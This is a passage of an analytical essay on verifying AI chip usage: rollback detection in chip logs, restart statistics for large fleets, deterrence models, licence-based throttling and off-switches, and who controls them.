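Even a proven rollback may be an accident. Data-centre staff sometimes restore a server's disk from last night's backup after a failed software update, which also rolls back the chip's log state. The resulting heads look exactly like those from a deliberate rollback. The chip can't determine the cause either, because a trusted program that has just restarted cannot distinguish a crash from an attack, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* points out.

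An ordinary crash shouldn't make the log shrink, since the chip saves its state before signing a report. But some drives confirm a write while the data is still in temporary memory, and a power cut at that moment erases the data. Faulty firmware could also save the wrong state or miscount the entries. A receiver would probably recognise a firmware fault quickly, because it would appear on many chips with the same firmware version soon after an update.

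Replacing a broken board ends one log and starts another under a new key. The LCM paper notes that with a monotonic counter, an administrator who moves a protected program to new hardware has to read the last counter value from the old machine, which is impossible if that machine is dead. With remote checkpointing, the receiver already holds the old chip's last head, so it can close that log at a known size and enrol the replacement. However, it still has to rely on the operator's claim that the old chip no longer works.

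### How many restarts a large fleet produces

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The figures are now a couple of years old, and newer chips may fail more or less often, but they give a rough idea of the scale. The rate is

$\dfrac{419}{16{,}384 \times 54} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-4}$

interruptions per chip per day. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour.

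The number of chips that restart after a fault depends on how the firmware works. If each fault restarts one server with eight chips, the receiver gets reports of about 380 chip restarts a day. But a fault in a large training run usually stops the whole job. If each stop restarted the logging firmware on all 16,384 chips in the job, there would be 776,000 chip restarts a day across the fleet, or nearly eight per chip. An unexplained restart would then be useless as a sign of rollback, so the logging firmware has to keep running when a training job crashes.

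Planned maintenance adds more restarts. Restarting every chip once a month to update software would average 3,300 restarts a day, although the operator could announce these in advance.

Three of Meta's 419 interruptions came from solid-state drives. At that rate, a fleet with 12,500 servers would have about 124 drive failures a year. If staff restored an older copy of the log state after each failure, the receiver would detect a real rollback by an honest operator roughly every three days.

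Keeping the log state on two drives would nearly eliminate this problem. If drives fail independently, both drives in some server would fail on the same day about once in 300 years. The state a chip needs to resume its log takes up less than a kilobyte, so the second copy costs almost nothing. A rule could require this copy and exclude log state from ordinary backups. Accidental rollbacks would then be rare enough for the receiver to investigate every proven rollback, and an operator who blamed a disk failure would have to explain how both copies were lost.

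False reports of dead chips are a bigger worry. Meta attributed 220 of the interruptions to faults in chips or their memory. If each fault had led to a replacement, which surely overstates the losses, a 100,000-chip fleet would lose about 9,000 chips a year at the same rate. An operator could then report thousands of working chips as dead without attracting attention, and 9,000 H100s can perform $10^{25}$ operations in only about a month.

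*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a similar problem, in which governments let chips "go missing" in a way they can plausibly deny. The simplest remedy is probably to make the operator hand over each dead chip for inspection or supervised destruction.

### Choosing what to investigate

At half an hour each, 47 incidents a day would keep three people busy full time. That is affordable for one fleet, but most of the work would be pointless, so a receiver would want to sort the incidents first.

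The receiver should investigate conflicting heads and shrunken logs first. Restarts that fit the pattern of hidden work should come next, such as hundreds of chips restarting together shortly before a report is due with no sign of a power fault, or a chip restarting after it misses a challenge. The receiver can leave most single-server restarts uninvestigated, but should add their missing time to the fleet's total and check a random sample against maintenance records.

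Daily restart totals can also help reveal rollbacks. If faults are independent, a fleet that averages 47 restarts a day will usually stay within about 14 of that figure. An operator who secretly ran 1,000 chips and rolled back their logs once a day would add 125 server restarts to each daily total, which would be obvious. Twelve extra restarts could go unnoticed on any one day, but repeated daily for a month they would add 360 to an expected 1,420, an excess that chance would almost never produce.

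Counting restarts works only if the receiver knows the normal restart rate. An operator who cheats from the first day sets a false baseline, so the receiver has to compare each operator with others that use the same chip. Honest sites will differ because of heat, power quality and maintenance, so a receiver might have to tolerate twice the average rate. With daily checkpoints, an operator could use that tolerance to hide the work of about 380 chips, or $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations a year. This is about half the EU threshold for a single model, so restart counts can't replace accounting for missing time.

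### When detection deters

CNAS distinguishes covert adversaries, who fear discovery, from open ones, who don't. Its report also describes a minimally adversarial setting, in which attackers spend little and are keen to avoid discovery.

A cloud company that depends on a vendor for its next delivery of chips probably belongs to the minimal setting, because it has little reason to risk even being questioned about unexplained restarts. A developer close to a legal threshold might be a covert adversary, and a state that has decided to leave an agreement could be an open adversary.

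For the first two, a simple inequality describes when detection is enough. Let $G$ be what the operator gains from evasion, $L$ what it loses if somebody discovers it, and $p$ the probability of discovery. If the operator keeps the gain either way, evasion doesn't pay when

$p \times L > G$.

Suppose a hidden training run is worth 50 million dollars and discovery would cost 500 million in fines and lost sales. The operator then has no financial reason to cheat if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent.

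Short offline windows help because they make the operator repeat the rollback more times. Suppose the operator has a 0.5 per cent chance of making a mistake in each window, such as restoring one chip from a copy that is one entry too old. A run that needs 29 one-day windows has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one mistake. If the operator has to use 758 one-hour windows instead, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

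However, a careful operator may automate the process and make no mistakes. Comparing heads then contributes nothing to $p$, and deterrence has to come from power meters, missing time, inspections and whistleblowers. This is the main weakness of relying on checkpoints alone. Although they catch careless operators, they only force careful ones to leave gaps, which other evidence may explain.

### Deterrence between states

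Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. In their model, keeping the agreement has a value of 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. Winning an unrestricted race is worth $U$. A race ends in catastrophe with probability $D$, and the state that cheats first wins with probability $w$ if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is then irrational if

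$U \times (1 - D) \times w < 1$.

The suggested values, $U = 1.5$ and $D = 0.1$, give a limit of $w < 0.74$. The figure for catastrophe is based partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. The speed of detection affects $w$. If the other state finds out quickly, it can respond before the cheater has built a lead, and the odds stay near even. A delay of several months would raise the odds.

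Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to $U$. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit on $w$ falls to 0.56, and even a small head start could make cheating attractive. They also state that cooperation is stable regardless of $w$ if $D$ exceeds $1/U$. This seems to be a slip, since their inequality implies a threshold of $1 - 1/U$. For $U = 3$, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 67 per cent, rather than 33.

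False alarms are a bigger problem in this model than for the company facing a fine, because the model assumes that the agreement collapses as soon as one side detects a violation. If disk failures in one honest fleet can produce a proven rollback every three days, such an agreement would collapse within a week. Aarne and Petrie accept that real violations come in degrees, and suggest that a state could rebuild trust by temporarily allowing more intrusive inspections. These inspections could also clear up a false alarm, if the parties agreed on the procedure beforehand.

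Deterrence fails when the operator expects to get what it wants before anyone can respond. In the first inequality, $L$ shrinks because nobody is left who can or will impose it. Aarne and Petrie consider an actor who could cause catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a short time. An agreement based only on verification would then be dangerous. Writing in April 2025, they thought this implausible if verification was close to real time, because the actor would have to finish within hours. Few of the arrangements for air-gapped sites provide verification nearly that fast.

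### Counters and licences

Ansari sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Remote checkpointing belongs to both monitoring and verification. The alternatives that try to prevent evasion don't all belong to one group, because a counter protects a record while a licence controls whether the chip runs.

A working monotonic counter in the chip has a clear advantage over remote checkpoints because it covers every saved entry, including those that no receiver has seen. But if the chip is designed not to continue from an old log, losing data can cause an outage. At the drive-failure rate above, about 1,000 chips a year would fail to start unless their operators kept second copies. Someone would need the authority to reset these chips, and an operator could try to abuse the reset procedure by destroying logs on purpose. A counter also doesn't prevent an operator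 from withholding the log.

Licences work differently. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues propose chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe the three parts of such a system, which are the licence itself, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. Petrie gives the steps for a version that counts clock cycles:

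1. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of cycles.
2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the identity is its own, and accepts the licence only if its number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip stores the new number and starts work.
4. The meter subtracts cycles from the allowance. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

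If the chip keeps its highest licence number on the operator's disk, step 3 brings back the rollback problem. The operator can use licence 7, restore the disk to its state before step 3, and use licence 7 again. A licence scheme therefore needs either protected memory or the start-up random number described earlier.

With random numbers, the regulator's own files become a crude usage record that the operator can't roll back. If the regulator has issued 100 licences of $10^{15}$ cycles each to a chip, that chip has run for at most $10^{17}$ cycles, whatever its log contains.

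The count overstates real use, because each restart destroys what is left of a licence. On average, a restart would waste half of a 5.8-day licence. With 380 restarts a day in a fleet of 100,000 chips, the wasted licences would equal about 1.1 per cent of the fleet's capacity. Over a year, the count would include $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations that never happened. One-day licences would reduce the waste to about 0.2 per cent, but the chips would have to make contact more often.

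### Slowing chips that stop reporting

One design can combine detection and prevention. The receiver's receipt for a valid checkpoint could also serve as a licence, so that a chip keeps full speed only while its reports arrive and pass the checks. A chip that missed its deadline would slow down instead of stopping. O'Gara and colleagues note that throttling could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. The obvious target for throttling would be the links between chips, as in Baker and colleagues' softer scheme.

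The chip would have to start in slow mode after every restart and stay there until it received a receipt tied to its new random number. Otherwise the operator could regain full speed by restarting it.

Suppose 10,000 H100s may run at full speed for one day after each receipt and at 5 per cent of full speed after that. If the operator stopped reporting for 30 days, the chips could do 2.45 days of full-speed work, or $8.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, compared with $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ without the slowdown. But an honest operator's chips would also slow down if the receiver failed. In a three-day outage, this operator would lose between 19,000 and 28,500 chip-days of work, depending on how recently the chips had received their last receipts.

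Mistakes also do more harm once they trigger a slowdown. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. In synchronised training, all the chips wait for the slowest one. If each chip has a one-in-a-million chance per day of slowing down by mistake, a run on 100,000 chips has nearly a 10 per cent chance of being held up each day. A receiver might therefore apply the slowdown automatically only for long silences and have a person review anything else.

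Aarne and Petrie mention that enforcement could also be softened by always allowing any computation on a sufficiently small cluster with limited network speed. A university laboratory with a few chips would then never depend on a receiver. The firmware would need a reliable way to determine how many chips it is connected to, and they think this kind of fallback would be technically very challenging in early versions.

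### Who could switch the chips off

A receiver that only collects heads can embarrass an operator or report it to the authorities, whereas a party that issues licences can shut down a company's data centres by letting its licences expire. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could abuse this power over individual users. With verification alone, the user knows what information it is providing and can refuse an illegal demand, though it may face consequences for refusing.

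One safeguard is to spread the power among several authorities, but the number of signatures required involves an uncomfortable choice. Petrie suggests requiring perhaps two thirds of the approved regulators to sign each licence, so that one leaked key isn't enough to forge licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that no single state can disable a rival's chips. With three authorities, the options are:

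| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Authorities that must refuse to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 1 |

Every step that protects against theft makes it easier to withhold licences. Requiring signatures from two of the three authorities is a reasonable compromise if all three are independent, but any two could then coerce the third by withholding licences.

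A stolen signing key defeats both approaches. An operator with a chip's key can sign any history it likes, and one with the licence issuer's key can grant itself unlimited use. A chip's key affects only that chip's record, but an issuer's key could unlock every chip that trusts it, so Petrie's off-switch design uses different issuing keys for different batches of chips. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the issuing keys in several places, because the chips would never run again if every copy were destroyed.

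Both approaches also reveal something about the operator. A checkpoint includes the log size and perhaps a meter reading. The regulator learns roughly the same thing from licence requests, since a chip that needs a new allowance every six days is plainly busy. Operators worried about leaks may also care how much data leaves the building. Petrie's off-switch sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers from its many security circuits, around ten times the size of a checkpoint with its proof.

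The history of the Clipper chip gives some reason to expect resistance. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s, and it gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A usage log is much less intrusive than a wiretap, but an off-switch under foreign control might provoke a similar reaction.

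### Changing the hardware

A firmware update could probably add remote checkpointing to a chip that already has a usable signing key and a suitable meter. The same is true of basic licences. In 2024, Petrie guessed that a rough prototype would take three months and a more robust version six. CNAS estimated that adequately hardened chips would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop.

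The off-switch needs new chips, each containing thousands of small circuits. Every circuit would control an essential operation and check its own licences, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, which is acceptable. The delay is harder to accept, because manufacturers keep selling chips without the circuits while engineers design the next generation.

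### The case for each approach

The best argument for prevention is that some operators will never report. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. If a smuggled chip can run without reporting, a receiver learns only that it has gone silent, whereas a chip that needs licences becomes useless when its allowance runs out. Petrie also notes that a regulator who finds chips missing during an inspection can stop issuing licences for them. An off signal would be no substitute, because the owner could shield the chip from it.

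Prevention also doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act. A regulator that detects a rollback at a large company may hesitate for months, especially if a restored backup could explain the evidence. A chip that stops automatically leaves less room for hesitation, although the regulator must still decide whether to switch it back on if the company asks.

Detection does less harm than enforcement when it fails. If the receiver's computers break down, the chips continue to work and the offline window grows. An operator who finds a flaw in a checkpointing system can hide some work, but nobody else's chips are locked. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse failure under enforcement, in which a state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips remain restricted. The rivals may then need a long time to free their own hardware, and if changing the rules requires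 everyone's signature, the cheater can block the change. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that verification is enough to control the risks.

They also acknowledge a drawback of verification agreements. Every state keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, and if the agreement broke down, all the states could switch their chips to forbidden work at once. Rules built into the chips would slow the resulting race.

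The choice doesn't have to be permanent. Petrie's licences have the same format whether firmware or dedicated hardware checks them, so the issuing system could stay in place when better chips arrive. CNAS suggests that manufacturers could build the mechanisms into chips and leave them unused until a threat appears. This would save years in an emergency, but customers would have to trust that the off-switch in their chips would stay inactive.
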